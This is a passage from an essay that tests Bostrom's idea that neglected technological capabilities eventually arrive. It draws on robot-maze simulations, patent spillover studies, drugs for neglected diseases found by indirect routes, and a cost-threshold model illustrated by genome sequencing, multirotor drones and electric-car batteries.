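But the advantage almost disappeared when Lehman and Stanley removed two of the maze's outer walls, which let robots keep finding new places to stop in the empty space outside without learning anything about the maze. Novelty search then succeeded in 5 of 100 runs and direct pursuit in 2, a difference that could easily be chance.

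Lehman and Stanley also measured novelty by where the robot finished, which is what matters for reaching a goal in a maze. Measuring it another way, such as by the robot's sequence of turns, might have helped less. Most research outside the neglected field pursues particular goals rather than novelty. It is more like sending robots to many other goals in the same maze, some of which lie on the way to the neglected one.

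In Arthur and Polak's simulation, by contrast, a narrower aim helped. With the longer list of needs, some runs took over 675,000 steps to find a four-bit adder, while the short list led to an eight-bit adder in under a tenth as many. This is probably because Arthur and Polak knew which simpler circuits lead to an adder and could ask for them, whereas the robots' only guide was their distance from the goal, which led them into dead ends. So neglect should slow progress most when people could have worked out the intermediate steps, and least when they would have guessed them wrongly.

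### From guns to bicycles

These cases are all artificial, but historians have also found parts moving between real industries. In *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910*, Rosenberg (1963) traced machine tools, which are powered machines that cut and shape metal or wood, through several American industries. Gunmakers used a lathe that copied the irregular shape of a gunstock, milling machines that cut metal with a rotating toothed wheel, and turret lathes that held several cutting tools at once. They also learned to shape hot metal by hammering it between dies, and sewing-machine makers had adopted this method by 1856.

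Sewing-machine factories made some of the first bicycles. In 1878 Albert Pope produced his first Columbia bicycle in a corner of the Weed Sewing Machine Company's plant in Hartford, Connecticut, and the Coventry Sewing Machine Company had made bicycles in England a decade earlier. Toolmakers developed new turret lathes to make bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders later used the lathes to make crankpins. By 1905, many factories that had made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars.

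Rosenberg calls this *technological convergence*. Guns, sewing machines and bicycles have different uses, but making them all requires accurately shaped metal parts. Gunmakers paid for better milling machines to make guns, and those machines later helped make bicycle production possible. Bresnahan (2019) applies Rosenberg's ideas to computing and communications in *Technological change in ICT*.

But a tool can take a long time to spread. Thomas Blanchard invented the gunstock lathe in about 1820, yet a British committee that toured American factories in 1853 found it remarkable that England had neglected it. The committee thought many other trades could use the lathe, and the British government bought some from a firm in Massachusetts. In the kitchen model, an ingredient is available for every recipe once it is in the basket, but in 1853 the lathe was available to American gunmakers and not,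 in practice, to most English ones.

The history also has a selection problem. We can trace where the bicycle's parts came from because the bicycle exists, but we can't do the same for products that are still missing a part. So Rosenberg's examples show that parts made for one purpose can serve another, but not how often they add up to a complete technology.

Even the bicycle needed some work done specifically for it. Its ball bearings required hardened balls that were almost perfectly round and all the same size, and only grinding could make them accurately enough. Toolmakers had to adapt their existing grinding machines, and the booming bicycle market gave them a good reason to do so. A neglected capability has no such market to encourage people to adapt existing tools for it.

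### What patents show

Patents cover many more fields, including those without a famous success. In *Innovation Network*, Acemoglu, Akcigit and Kerr (2016) studied 1.8 million US patents. Patents cite the earlier patents they build on, so they used citations from 1975 to 1994 to map which fields draw on which others. They then predicted each field's patenting from 1995 to 2004 from the number of recent patents in the fields it draws on, which they call its *upstream* fields.

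For example, patents on chemical coatings and patents on nuclear and X-ray technology appeared at similar rates between 1975 and 1984. Nuclear and X-ray technology drew about a quarter of its upstream input from electrical measuring and testing, and coatings drew a similar share from miscellaneous chemical technologies. Over the next ten years, those chemical technologies grew much faster than electrical measuring and testing. After 1995, coatings grew twice as much as nuclear and X-ray technology.

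Across all fields, upstream patenting explained 55% of the variation in patenting levels. Some of that could be because large fields tend to stay large. When Acemoglu and colleagues looked only at changes within each field over time, upstream patenting explained 14% of the variation. They also checked whether the pattern could come from the fields that use a technology rather than those that supply it, and found that the suppliers mattered most. But their results depend on including at least some computer and communications fields.

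So fields appear to benefit from research that others have paid for, which economists call a *spillover*. But most of the benefit comes from the same or closely related fields. One year after a patent's invention, 62% of the citations it receives come from its own narrow class, and after ten years 51% still do. Only about ten upstream classes clearly affected each class, and the effect faded beyond those.

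This is worse for neglected capabilities than the kitchen model implies. A neglected field has few earlier patents of its own to build on, so it depends more on neighbouring fields. If people neglect those too, a boom in a distant field may do little for it. Patent counts can't show how often this happens, because they measure how much people invent, not whether a particular capability eventually arrives. Acemoglu and colleagues also leave open whether large leaps follow the same pattern as ordinary inventions.

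### The part that nothing else needs

This mechanism fails if a capability needs a part that has no other use. Suppose nine of a capability's ten parts are shared and the tenth is useful only for this capability. If *q* is the chance that somebody makes the tenth part, the chance of having all ten is *f*⁹ × *q*. As the shared parts arrive, *f*⁹ rises to 1 and the chance of having all ten rises to *q*, but no higher. If nobody makes the tenth part, *q* is zero, and progress on the other nine makes no difference.

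On Arthur and Polak's shorter list of needs, hardly anything except the larger adders used a full adder, so once they stopped making it a goal in itself, the simulation didn't arrive at it by working on the other needs.

The more parts a technology has, the more likely it is to need one that has no other use. If one part in twenty has no other use, about 40% of ten-part products and over 99% of hundred-part products need at least one such part. Nobody knows the real proportion, but Arthur (2009), in *Does Technology Evolve?*, observes that most new technologies are useful only for their own purpose and that only a few become building blocks for others. If he is right, much of the work people do elsewhere adds nothing to the stock of shared parts.

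CargoLifter, a German airship company, could buy engines and navigation instruments from industries that already made them. But it had to build its own hangar, because nobody else needed one for an airship 260 metres long. The hangar was 360 metres long, and after CargoLifter became insolvent, new owners turned it into an indoor tropical holiday resort.

The molecular assembler may also need a part that few people outside molecular nanotechnology want, the bonding machine at the end of every path to an assembler. Drug companies pay for protein design, but it could keep improving for another century without anyone building that machine.

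A part that is useful only for the neglected capability may gain another use later, just as the magnetron, which was used in radar, came to be used in cooking. Engineers may also find a design that doesn't need the part. Otherwise, somebody has to make it specifically for the neglected capability, and whether that happens depends on how much the part costs and whether anyone cares enough to pay for it.

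## Medical research that reached goals it was not aimed at

Medicine is a good place to look for indirect routes, because funders record much of their spending by disease. If money for cancer research leads to a treatment for a parasitic infection, we can see from the records that nobody funded the work with that infection in mind. We can also specify a capability in advance, such as treating a particular disease, without knowing what kind of drug will do it.

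### Following chance money

*Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2019) examines the effect of funding from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), the world's largest public funder of medical research. It looks at grant applications that narrowly won or narrowly missed funding. Comparing well-funded fields with poorly funded ones wouldn't show the effect of funding, because promising fields tend to attract more of it.

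About 180 committees rank NIH grant applications, and each committee covers a scientific topic, such as cell signalling. The money comes from 27 institutes and centres, most of which cover a disease or a part of the body. An institute must fund its applications in order of rank until its budget runs out. Applications just above and just below the cut-off are probably about equally good, so which ones get funded is largely luck.

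Suppose five cancer applications on cell signalling fall close to the funding cut-off, and each asks for $2 million. On average half of them should succeed, which would bring in $5 million. If only two succeed, the field gets $4 million, or $1 million less than expected. Azoulay and colleagues calculated this difference for about 14,000 combinations of disease, topic and year. Fields that got more than expected one year did no better than others the year before or the year after, as we would expect if the difference was due to luck.

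They then looked for the results in company patents. Scientists acknowledge their grants in their papers, and patents cite the papers they build on, so they could trace money from a grant to a patent, whatever the disease and however long it took. They also counted patents that cited only papers similar to the funded ones, in case the grants had replaced research that companies would have paid for themselves. An extra $10 million led to about 2.7 more company patents in total. This estimate is imprecise, with a 95% range from roughly zero to 5.3, but a comparison using all the funding, not just the lucky part, gave a similar 3.2 with much less uncertainty.

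To see which diseases benefited, Azoulay and colleagues assigned each patent to the institute that had funded the most papers it cited. An extra $10 million for one disease led to 1.4 more patents for that disease and 2.2 more for others. These two figures were estimated separately, so they don't add up to 2.7. The comparison using all the funding gave 2.7 more patents for the same disease and 2.3 more for others. So about half the patents concerned a disease other than the one the money was for. Azoulay and colleagues suggest that this is partly because many diseases raise the same scientific questions. For example, the cancer institute might pay for a study of cell division in frog embryos that could also help people who study how tissue regrows.

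Having a practical aim also seems to make little difference. *NIH funding helps generate private-sector patents* (2017) describes a related study in which Li, Azoulay and Sampat found no significant difference between basic and applied grants in how often they helped generate patents.

But most patents never become treatments. The same $10 million led to only about 0.05 patents on approved drugs, and an approved drug has eight patents on average, so each drug took about $1.5 billion in funding. The study also compares areas that received somewhat more money with areas that received somewhat less, so it can't show what happens to a disease that receives almost none. Companies apply for patents where they expect customers, and the estimate combines all other diseases, so the main beneficiaries of cancer funding could have been diabetes and heart disease, which are not neglected.

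### From livestock to river blindness

Few companies would pay to study river blindness, a disease caused by a worm that blackflies spread. Over 99% of the people who have it live in Africa. The worm's larvae move through the skin and eyes. Until the 1980s, the available drugs were too weak or too dangerous to give to whole villages.

In the 1970s, Satoshi Omura's team at the Kitasato Institute in Tokyo isolated a new microbe from soil collected at a Japanese golf course. William Campbell's team at the American company Merck used the microbe to develop ivermectin, a drug against parasites in animals. Merck began selling it for livestock in 1981.

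The work changed purpose because ivermectin also killed the larvae of worms related to the one that causes river blindness. According to *Onchocerciasis drug development*, its effect on these worms in animals, particularly heartworm in dogs, led to tests in people. Early tests took place in Senegal, on people with light infections. *Perspectives on the utility of moxidectin for the control of parasitic nematodes* reports that ivermectin cleared the larvae from their skin and eyes and caused few of the severe reactions that patients had to the older drug diethylcarbamazine. In 1987 Merck promised to give ivermectin away for as long as it was needed against river blindness. Hopkins (2018), in *Onchocerciasis then and now*, calls this commitment unprecedented.

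By the time of the first human tests, the animal market had given Merck a reason to find the drug, learn to make it and show that it worked in living animals.

### From cancer to sleeping sickness

Sleeping sickness is almost always fatal without treatment. Trypanosomes, single-celled parasites carried by tsetse flies, cause the disease. From 1949 the main drug for its late stage was melarsoprol, an arsenic compound that itself killed 2–5% of patients.

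In the 1970s chemists at the Merrell Research Institute in Strasbourg designed a cancer drug, eflornithine. It blocks an enzyme that makes polyamines, which cells need in order to divide. In cancer patients it had many side effects and little benefit. *The Drugs of Sleeping Sickness* explains that mammals replace half of the enzyme in about 20 minutes, which is too quick for the drug to work well.

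Ebikeme (2014) describes in *The Death and Life of the Resurrection Drug* how eflornithine came to be used against sleeping sickness. Cyrus Bacchi, a biochemist who studied trypanosomes, had become interested in their polyamines after failing to purify one of their enzymes. He heard about the drug at a conference in New Hampshire in 1977 but could get only 25 milligrams, too little to treat infected mice. Two years later he returned to the conference and met a man from Merrell, who sent him 25 grams. Bacchi put it in the mice's drinking water, and they survived.

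He published the result in 1980. Simon Van Nieuwenhove, a doctor working in southern Sudan, then took eflornithine there in his suitcase and gave it to 20 patients in fruit juice. It cured most of them, and American regulators approved it for sleeping sickness in 1990.

Steverding (2010), in *The development of drugs for treatment of sleeping sickness*, writes that eflornithine became a treatment for the disease "largely by accident". That is true of the drug's origin, since Merrell's chemists weren't thinking about trypanosomes. But Bacchi was studying them, and he spent two years trying to get enough of the drug to test. If nobody had been studying trypanosomes in 1977, eflornithine would still have existed, but it might have been a long time before anyone gave it to an infected mouse.

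The drug's manufacturer stopped making it in 1999 because it cost too much to produce. In 2000, American regulators approved an eflornithine cream that slows facial hair growth. People were outraged that women in rich countries could buy the drug for their faces while patients in Africa were dying without it, and in 2001 the company Aventis agreed to produce it for sleeping sickness. *Iwilfin (eflornithine) approved by the FDA* describes the drug's American approval in 2023 for neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer, which meant that it reached its original goal about forty-five years late.

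Miltefosine has a similar history. Its developers meant it for breast cancer and other tumours, but its side effects on the gut were too severe for use as a cancer pill. In the mid-1980s laboratory researchers found by chance that it killed *Leishmania*, the parasite that causes leishmaniasis. *Towards elimination of visceral leishmaniasis in the Indian subcontinent* records that TDR, a tropical disease programme based at the World Health Organization (WHO), then supported clinical trials jointly with the manufacturer. *Current challenges in treatment options for visceral leishmaniasis in India* reports that 94% of patients had a long-term cure in the last of these trials before India approved the drug in 2002. Miltefosine is still the only oral treatment for leishmaniasis, according to *Cutaneous leishmaniasis*, a review from January 2026.

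### From diabetes to obesity

The best-known recent example is drugs that imitate incretins, the gut hormones that prompt the pancreas to release insulin after a meal. Companies wanted to treat diabetes with one of these hormones, GLP-1, but the natural hormone breaks down within minutes. Exenatide, a longer-lasting substitute that copies a substance in the venom of the Gila monster, a lizard, went on sale for type 2 diabetes in 2005.

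Early evidence suggested that drugs based on GLP-1 might also treat obesity. In 1996 researchers in London reported that rats ate much less after an injection of GLP-1 into the brain, and diabetes patients who took the new drugs tended to lose weight. Weight loss became a goal when the Danish company Novo Nordisk tested its diabetes drug liraglutide on people who had obesity but not diabetes. American regulators approved liraglutide for diabetes in 2010 and for obesity in 2014.

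Later drugs worked much better. In the STEP 1 trial (2021), which followed 1,961 adults for 68 weeks, people taking semaglutide lost 14.9% of their weight on average, while those taking a placebo lost 2.4%. In SURMOUNT-1 (2022), people on the highest dose of tirzepatide, which imitates two incretins, lost 20.9% in 72 weeks. In a trial published in 2025 that compared the two drugs directly, people lost 20.2% with tirzepatide and 13.7% with semaglutide. In December 2025 the WHO conditionally recommended drugs of this kind for the long-term treatment of obesity in adults, and American regulators approved semaglutide as a weight-loss pill. Novo Nordisk began selling the pill in January 2026.

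But companies had tried to treat obesity directly for decades, so it was not a neglected goal. They had to withdraw fenfluramine in 1997, rimonabant in 2008 and sibutramine in 2010 because of dangerous side effects. The incretin drugs show that an indirect route can succeed where direct attempts keep failing, as with the simulated robots that got through the maze more often when they ignored the exit. We can't tell from this case whether anyone would have followed up the weight loss if there had been no money in it.

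Not all attempts to find further uses have worked. In November 2025 Novo Nordisk announced that semaglutide had failed to slow Alzheimer's disease in two trials with about 3,800 participants.

### How many neglected diseases got a drug

Anyone can collect stories like these, so we need to compare them with the total. Trouiller, Olliaro and colleagues (2002), in *Drug Development For Neglected Diseases*, counted 1,393 drugs with new active ingredients that reached the market between 1975 and 1999. Only 16, or about 1%, were for tropical diseases or tuberculosis, although these diseases accounted for 11% of the healthy years of life lost to illness and early death worldwide.

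Many of the few drugs that did arrive came indirectly. Doctors Without Borders looked at the origins of 13 drugs for tropical diseases that reached the market between 1975 and 1997. The Nation's *Millions for Viagra, Pennies for Diseases of the Poor* reports that only four of them came from industry research aimed at those diseases. California Healthline's *DRUG RESEARCH* reports that five came from veterinary research, two were modified versions of old drugs, and two came from the US military. The five veterinary drugs count as indirect, but the two military ones probably don't, since the US Army wanted malaria drugs for its own soldiers.

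Pedrique, Strub-Wourgaft and colleagues (2013), in *The drug and vaccine landscape for neglected diseases (2000–11)*, found a similar pattern in the next twelve years. Of 850 new medical products, 37 were for neglected diseases. Only four of the 37 were drugs with new active ingredients, while ten were existing drugs with a new use. Two of these ten already treated the same disease or another form of it. The other eight, twice the number of drugs with new active ingredients, were originally for other diseases. They included miltefosine, the antiviral ribavirin, and three general antibiotics that doctors began to use against drug-resistant tuberculosis.

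Drugs for neglected diseases therefore often arrive indirectly, but this has not come close to making up for the missing direct research. If it had, neglected diseases would have received about as many new drugs as other diseases, relative to the harm they do. In Trouiller and colleagues' figures, tropical diseases and tuberculosis received about 0.1 new drugs for every million years of healthy life lost, while cancer, heart disease and nervous system disorders each received about 1.3. The 0.1 figure already includes ivermectin and eflornithine.

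Pedrique and colleagues also assessed whether each of 49 neglected diseases could be prevented or had at least two safe, effective treatments that suited local conditions. Only 11 met this standard. It is fairly strict, because a disease with only one good drug fails it, but for 13 of the diseases that failed, nobody was running clinical research to fill the gap. These included mycetoma, a chronic infection that eats into the skin and bone, usually of the foot.

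The most recent comparable count, in *Disease foci of pharmaceutical research and development* (Malan, Lasseur and colleagues, 2024), uses the WHO's register of drug names, which companies usually apply for during early clinical trials. Over half of the names that companies proposed between 2013 and 2022 were for drugs that act on cancer or the immune system. No new drug against parasitic worms has reached the market since moxidectin, which also started out as a veterinary drug. Moxidectin got its name in about 1990, but regulators didn't approve it for river blindness until 2018.

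This count may miss some indirect arrivals. Malan and colleagues grouped drugs by how the company said they worked when it applied for the name, so a drug that is later used for a different purpose can stay in its old group. For example, they mention GLP-1 drugs only in connection with diabetes.

Their examples also show how long an indirect route can take. Fexinidazole was named in 1977 as a general drug against microbes. It became a treatment for sleeping sickness about forty years later, after the non-profit Drugs for Neglected Diseases initiative developed it with Sanofi. A defender of Bostrom could fairly say that other old drugs may work against mycetoma but have not been tried, and that a count covering twelve or even twenty-five years covers too short a period to rule this out.

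The veterinary drugs suggest that a neglected disease is more likely to benefit from research aimed elsewhere if it resembles a profitable one. Cattle, sheep and dogs get worms too, and their owners will pay for treatment, so river blindness was closely related to a profitable field. This fits what Acemoglu and colleagues found in patents generally, where most of the benefit of research stays in the same field or goes to closely related ones.

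### Working backwards from success

Much of the older evidence on where useful research comes from shares a flaw with the drug histories. In the 1960s the US Department of Defense ran Project Hindsight, which traced the origins of 20 weapons systems through about 700 contributions from research and development. The investigators classed 91% of these as technology and 9% as science, with only 0.3% coming from science without a practical aim. The National Science Foundation, which funds basic research, then paid for TRACES (1968), which covered five innovations, including the video recorder and the contraceptive pill, and went further back in time. Its investigators attributed about 70% of the key events to research done with no particular use in mind.

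So each sponsor got an answer that suited the research it paid for. The answer depends heavily on how far back one looks, because the oldest contributions to an invention tend to come from the most basic research.

In 1976, Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps identified 529 papers that had been essential to ten major advances in treating heart and lung disease. They judged that 41% of the papers reported work that had no clinical aim when it was done. Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in 2003 and concluded that its findings were neither repeatable nor reliable.

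But even a perfect study of this kind couldn't show how often neglected goals are reached. Suppose researchers reach 30 goals by aiming at them and 20 more by accident. A study that traces these 50 successes would find that 40% were accidents. The 20 accidents could have come from 25 neglected goals, in which case 80% were reached anyway and neglect did little harm, or from 2,000, in which case only 1% were. The study would find 40% either way, because it traces only the goals that were reached.

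Estimates of how often public research leads to new drugs depend heavily on whether a study starts with the drugs or the grants. Azoulay and colleagues cite Sampat and Lichtenberg, who started with drugs approved between 1988 and 2005 and found that over 40% of them cited a paper with NIH funding. Schulthess, Bowen and colleagues (2022), in *The Relative Contributions of NIH and Private Sector Funding*, started with 23,230 NIH grants from the year 2000 and found 18 approved treatments, or about one for every 1,300 grants. They followed the grants only through associated patents, so they will have missed drugs that drew on published papers alone. Both findings could be right, because public research may contribute to a large share of drugs even though very few grants lead to one.

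Counts of neglected diseases probably make indirect arrival look rarer than it is, while the look-back studies can make it look more common. The counts are based on lists of diseases that still cause harm, so a disease that a veterinary drug had wiped out in 1985 might never have appeared on them. River blindness is still listed because ivermectin kills the larvae but not the adult worms, so people have to keep taking it for years.

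A fair test would list the neglected goals first and then wait to see which were reached. The 13 diseases for which Pedrique and colleagues found a gap and no clinical research in 2011 come close to such a list. Someone could count how many have since gained a good treatment, and how many of those treatments came from work on something else. The counts probably wouldn't show much yet, since fexinidazole took about forty years.

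## How better instruments and understanding make a neglected route cheap

In Bostrom's second mechanism, somebody eventually takes the direct route on purpose. He argues that by then, instruments and general understanding have improved so much that a tiny effort is enough. Luck matters less here than it usually does when a drug turns out to work against a second disease. How long the capability takes to arrive depends on what it would cost to develop now, how fast that cost falls and how much anyone will spend.

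### A threshold model

Suppose that a capability would cost C₀ to develop today and that the cost falls at a steady rate *g*. After *t* years, the cost is:

C(t) = C₀e^(−gt)

Suppose also that the most anyone will spend on it is *b*. Somebody attains the capability once the cost has fallen to *b*, which takes this many years:

T = ln(C₀/b)/g

If the capability costs $1 billion today and the budget is $1 million, the cost has to fall by a factor of 1,000. This takes about 69 years if *g* is 10% a year and about 23 years if it is 30%. (These rates work like continuously compounded interest, so the cost actually falls by 9.5% or 26% over a full year.)

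The logarithm helps Bostrom's case because a capability that is a million times too expensive takes only twice as long to arrive as one that is a thousand times too expensive. A smaller budget also causes only a modest delay. The rate *g* matters much more. At 1%, a capability that is a thousand times too expensive takes 690 years to arrive.

The model assumes that the cost can keep falling towards zero. But the work may always need a large building, a rare material or a year of somebody's time. If the cost has a floor *F*, only the part above the floor shrinks:

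C(t) = F + (C₀ − F)e^(−gt)

With a floor of $2 million and *g* at 10%, the cost is about $3 million after 69 years and $2.05 million after a century. It never falls to $1 million, so the capability never arrives on that budget. A floor of $900,000, just below the budget, delays the capability's arrival from 69 years to 92.

The cost can also level off because improvement slows down. If *g* starts at 30% but shrinks by 5% of its value each year, the cost never falls by more than a factor of about 400 and levels off at about $2.5 million. Computing may be slowing in this way. *Moore's Law is dead, long live Moore's Law!* (2022) argues that growth in computing power is gradually slowing, although it cautiously predicts another 20 years of growth.

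Some economic models assume that the cost of a technology has no floor above zero. Hoppe (2002), in *The Timing of New Technology Adoption*, describes one by Jennifer Reinganum in which the cost of adopting a technology falls towards zero, so firms always adopt it eventually if it brings them any profit. Bostrom needs only the slightly weaker assumption that the cost falls below what somebody will pay.

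### Three reasons for the fall

The cost of developing something is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the cost of each. If researchers needed 1,000 attempts, and each required $500,000 of measurement and $500,000 of parts, the total would be $1 billion.

Better instruments make measurement cheaper. Researchers also need fewer attempts when they have better theory, because they can rule out bad designs without building them. For example, working out the shape of a protein often took months or years in the laboratory, but AlphaFold can usually predict it in minutes. Parts also get cheaper when factories mass-produce them for some other market.

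If theory cuts the number of attempts from 1,000 to ten, the total cost falls to $10 million. If measurement and parts also become ten times cheaper, it falls to $1 million.

But if measurement becomes free and nothing else changes, the project still costs $500 million, because researchers have to buy the same number of parts. Whatever improves least comes to make up most of the cost, and the total cannot fall below it. So a large improvement in one instrument may do little to make a neglected capability cheaper if most of the expense lies elsewhere.

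### When it pays to wait

If a project is getting cheaper or faster, that is also a reason to put it off. In 1999 Gottbrath, Bailin and colleagues, in *The Effects of Moore's Law and Slacking on Large Computations*, worked out when this makes sense for a long calculation. They assumed that the computing power a fixed budget can buy doubles every 18 months. If a calculation would take *N* months on today's computer, and you wait *s* months before buying one, you finish after this many months:

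s + N × 2^(−s/18)

If a calculation would take less than 26 months today, waiting only delays the result. If it would take longer, the fastest plan is to wait until a new computer could do it in 26 months. A calculation that would take 41 months today finishes about three months sooner if you wait a year before starting. One that would take a century finishes in about ten and a half years if you wait about eight years before starting.

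Computers take 26 months, or 1/*g*, to become *e* (about 2.7) times faster. The same rule applies to any project whose speed depends on improving tools. If the tools improve by 10% a year, a project that would take more than ten years finishes sooner if people wait before starting it. At 30%, the threshold is just over three years. So ignoring a very long project for a while may not delay it, as long as the tools keep improving without it.

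The argument assumes that people buy one computer and use it throughout. If they could upgrade halfway through, starting early would do no harm. It also assumes that the trend continues, and *Simulations* (2012), which repeats the argument, warns that Moore's law is only an extrapolation and will fail at some point.

In *Optimal timing of innovations* (1968), the economist Yoram Barzel studied a related problem, in which waiting is best but competition prevents it. Haddock explains Barzel's argument in *First Possession Versus Optimal Timing* with an example about farmland. A farmer's labour and equipment earn 200 a year in the East. On an unclaimed plot in the West they would earn less at first, but the amount would rise by 10 every year. The best time to move is when the western plot would also earn 200.

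If the first person to arrive keeps the land, somebody will move a year early to get it, somebody else will move two years early, and so on. At a discount rate of 10%, this race ends with the plot occupied ten years too soon, when the losses of the early years exactly cancel the later gains.

Barzel thought that firms exploit technological opportunities too early because nobody owns the opportunities, much as fishing fleets take fish too fast when nobody owns the fish. Kitch (1977), in *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, writes that Barzel's remedy was to grant or auction exclusive rights to develop an opportunity. Kitch thinks patents already do this, because inventors can patent something long before it is good enough to sell.

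In the threshold model, suppose our $1 billion capability is worth $1 million to whoever attains it first. Firms racing each other will pay for it as soon as the cost falls to $1 million, in year 69. A firm with no rivals would make nothing by acting then. It does best to wait until the cost has fallen to *r*/(*r* + *g*) of the value, where *r* is the interest rate and *g* is the rate at which the cost falls. With *r* at 5% and *g* at 10%, that is a third of the value, which the cost reaches in year 80.

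So the budget *b* can be well below what the capability is worth. Hardly anyone races to reach a neglected capability, so even someone who wants it has a reason to wait. In this example, though, she waits only eleven years longer than the racing firms would have.

### Reading a genome

Genome sequencing means finding the order of the roughly three billion chemical letters in a person's DNA. NHGRI, the US government's genome research institute, estimates that the first human genome cost between $500 million and $1 billion. The more familiar figure of $2.7 billion is what the United States spent on the whole Human Genome Project, including work on other organisms and on ethics. When the project ended in 2003, sequencing another human genome with the same methods would have cost about $50 million.

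NHGRI also tracks costs at the sequencing centres it funds. DataHub's *Genome Sequencing Costs* gives the first and last figures in this series, and NHGRI's own account gives the two in between:

| Date | Cost of one human genome | Average time to halve since the previous date |
|---|---|---|
| September 2001 | $95 million | |
| 2006 | $14 million | 21 months |
| Late 2015 | under $1,500 | 9 months |
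| 2022 | about $500 | 4 years |

The cost of sequencing a genome fell by a factor of 190,000 in about twenty years, but not at a steady rate. Someone extending the 2001–2006 trend would have expected a $1,500 genome in about 2030, while someone extending the 2006–2015 trend would have expected to pay a few dollars by 2022. The threshold model helps show what matters, but these errors suggest it predicts dates poorly.

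The fast fall in cost came mostly from better instruments. From January 2008, the centres' figures are based on machines that read enormous numbers of short fragments at once, rather than on an older chemical method. The fragments were 75 to 150 letters long on the most common machines, compared with 500 to 600 before, so NHGRI assumes that these machines have to read each part of the genome 30 times on average instead of six. The total cost still fell because the machines were so cheap to run.

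Better understanding helped too. The figures since 2008 are based on the assumption that researchers can compare the fragments with an existing human genome, which the first team didn't have. This comparison makes it much easier to put the fragments in order.

Companies now claim even lower prices. Ultima Genomics claimed to have reached the $100 genome, according to GEN, a biotechnology news outlet. Then, in February 2026, Element Biosciences announced a machine that it said could also read a genome for $100, according to Human Progress' *San Diego startup goes toe-to-toe with gene-sequencing giant Illumina* (2026). SanDiegOmics' *Element Joins the High-Throughput Market with the VITARI Platform* compares this with $200 for Illumina, the market leader, and $80 for Ultima. These prices aren't directly comparable with NHGRI's series, which includes labour, administration and a share of the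 cost of the machines. Element's machine will cost $689,000.

Cheap sequencing has reached some neglected areas of medicine. In 2016 researchers published the genome of *Madurella mycetomatis*, a fungus that causes mycetoma, the disfiguring infection on which nobody was running clinical research in 2011. The genome has a little under 40 million letters. At the 2003 cost per letter, reading it would have cost about $600,000, a lot for a field with so little money. By 2016 reading it was a minor expense.

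But the effort was tiny only for the people who used the improved machines, because others had already paid to develop them. NHGRI's cost series excludes the development of better sequencing technology, and Ultima alone had raised almost $600 million by the time it announced its $100 genome.

### Small multirotor aircraft

A multirotor is an aircraft with several lifting rotors, usually four or more. In 1922 the engineer George de Bothezat flew a four-rotor machine for the US Army in Dayton, Ohio, and in 1924 Étienne Oehmichen flew another around a one-kilometre circuit in France. De Bothezat's machine made about a hundred flights but never rose more than about five metres. It was underpowered and mechanically complicated, and hovering kept the pilot so busy that he could hardly attempt to go anywhere. The Army gave up in 1924 after spending $200,000 (over $3.5 million in today's money).

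Helicopters with one main rotor took over in the 1940s. Apart from a few experiments, engineers left the multirotor alone for decades.

A modern small multirotor is mechanically much simpler. Each propeller has its own electric motor, and the aircraft steers only by changing the motors' speeds. A chip reads motion sensors and adjusts the motors hundreds of times a second, which no human pilot could do. Gyroscopes good enough for aircraft used to cost thousands of dollars. Then makers of cars, game consoles and phones began to buy tiny motion sensors by the million, and by about 2010 a phone's gyroscope cost a few dollars. Portable electronics also created a market for light lithium batteries.

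In 2010 the French company Parrot began selling a four-rotor aircraft with a camera, the AR.Drone, for $299. Within a few years, a palm-sized one cost about $50.

These prices don't form a proper cost series, because the Army wanted to lift a person and Parrot wanted to lift a camera. Single-rotor helicopters had long since given people the first capability. What the small multirotor added was a steady flying camera that ordinary people could afford. (Multirotors now carry people as well. In 2023 Chinese regulators certified a pilotless two-seater made by the company EHang.)

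C₀ is also hard to determine, because in 1924 no sum of money would have bought a gyroscope weighing less than a gram, or a chip to read it. The cost of a small multirotor was prohibitive for most of the period from 1924 to 2010, then fell very quickly once the last few parts became available. We would expect this sudden fall, rather than a steady one, for a product that needs many parts at once.

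### Electric cars

Around 1900, roughly a third of the cars in the United States were electric. They ran on lead batteries, which were heavy for the energy they held, and by the 1930s petrol cars had almost completely replaced electric ones.

The battery that revived electric cars came from portable electronics. Sony began selling lithium-ion batteries in 1991 for its video cameras, and makers of laptops and phones soon wanted them too. Tesla's first car, the Roadster, launched in 2008 with a battery pack of nearly 7,000 cells of the kind used in laptops.

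Such packs were still very expensive. McKerracher (2025), in *New Record Lows for Battery Prices*, reports that the average price of a lithium-ion pack in an annual survey by the research firm BloombergNEF fell from $1,474 per kilowatt-hour in 2010 to $108 in 2025, a drop of 93% after inflation. At those prices, a 60-kilowatt-hour car battery would have cost about $88,000 in 2010 and $6,500 in 2025. Car batteries alone averaged slightly less, at under $100 per kilowatt-hour for the second year running.

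Over the whole period, the price halved about every four years. Energy-Storage.news' *Li-ion battery pack prices fell 8% since last year* (2025) gives the average as $139 in 2023 and $115 in 2024. BloombergNEF expects the price to fall only 3% in 2026, to $105, according to EVXL's *Global EV Battery Prices to Drop 3% in 2026, BloombergNEF Forecasts* (2025). At that rate, the price would take over twenty years to halve again.

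The cost of mining metals for batteries may put a floor under battery prices and slow their decline, but the floor depends on the type of battery. Many car batteries contain nickel and cobalt, while lithium iron phosphate batteries contain neither. McKerracher writes that cobalt prices rose sharply in 2025 but battery prices didn't, partly because manufacturers had moved to iron phosphate. So a cost floor can apply to just one technology, and people may get below it by switching to another with the same capability.

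Prices can also fall faster than costs. In 2025, Chinese factories made over twice as many cells for stationary storage as the world installed, and competition between them pushed prices down. The average price of a stationary storage pack fell by 45% in a year, to $70 per kilowatt-hour. McKerracher thinks lower profit margins explain only part of the general fall in battery prices, but some of that fall could reverse if the glut ends.

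A technology also becomes affordable at different times in different places. In China, where battery packs averaged $84 per kilowatt-hour, electric cars already cost no more than petrol ones in almost every class. Packs cost 44% more in North America and 56% more in Europe, where electric cars are still more expensive than petrol ones.

Electric cars fit Bostrom's mechanism well until about 2008. By then, sales of portable electronics had funded the development of a battery good enough that a small company tried again to build an electric car. Much of the fall in battery costs since 2010 came after carmakers and governments had begun to spend heavily on electric cars, so it is weak evidence about neglected technologies.

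### The wiring of a mouse brain

All three of these histories end in success, which is partly why people tell them. Nobody has yet produced a mouse *connectome*, a complete map of the neurons in the animal's brain and the connections between them.

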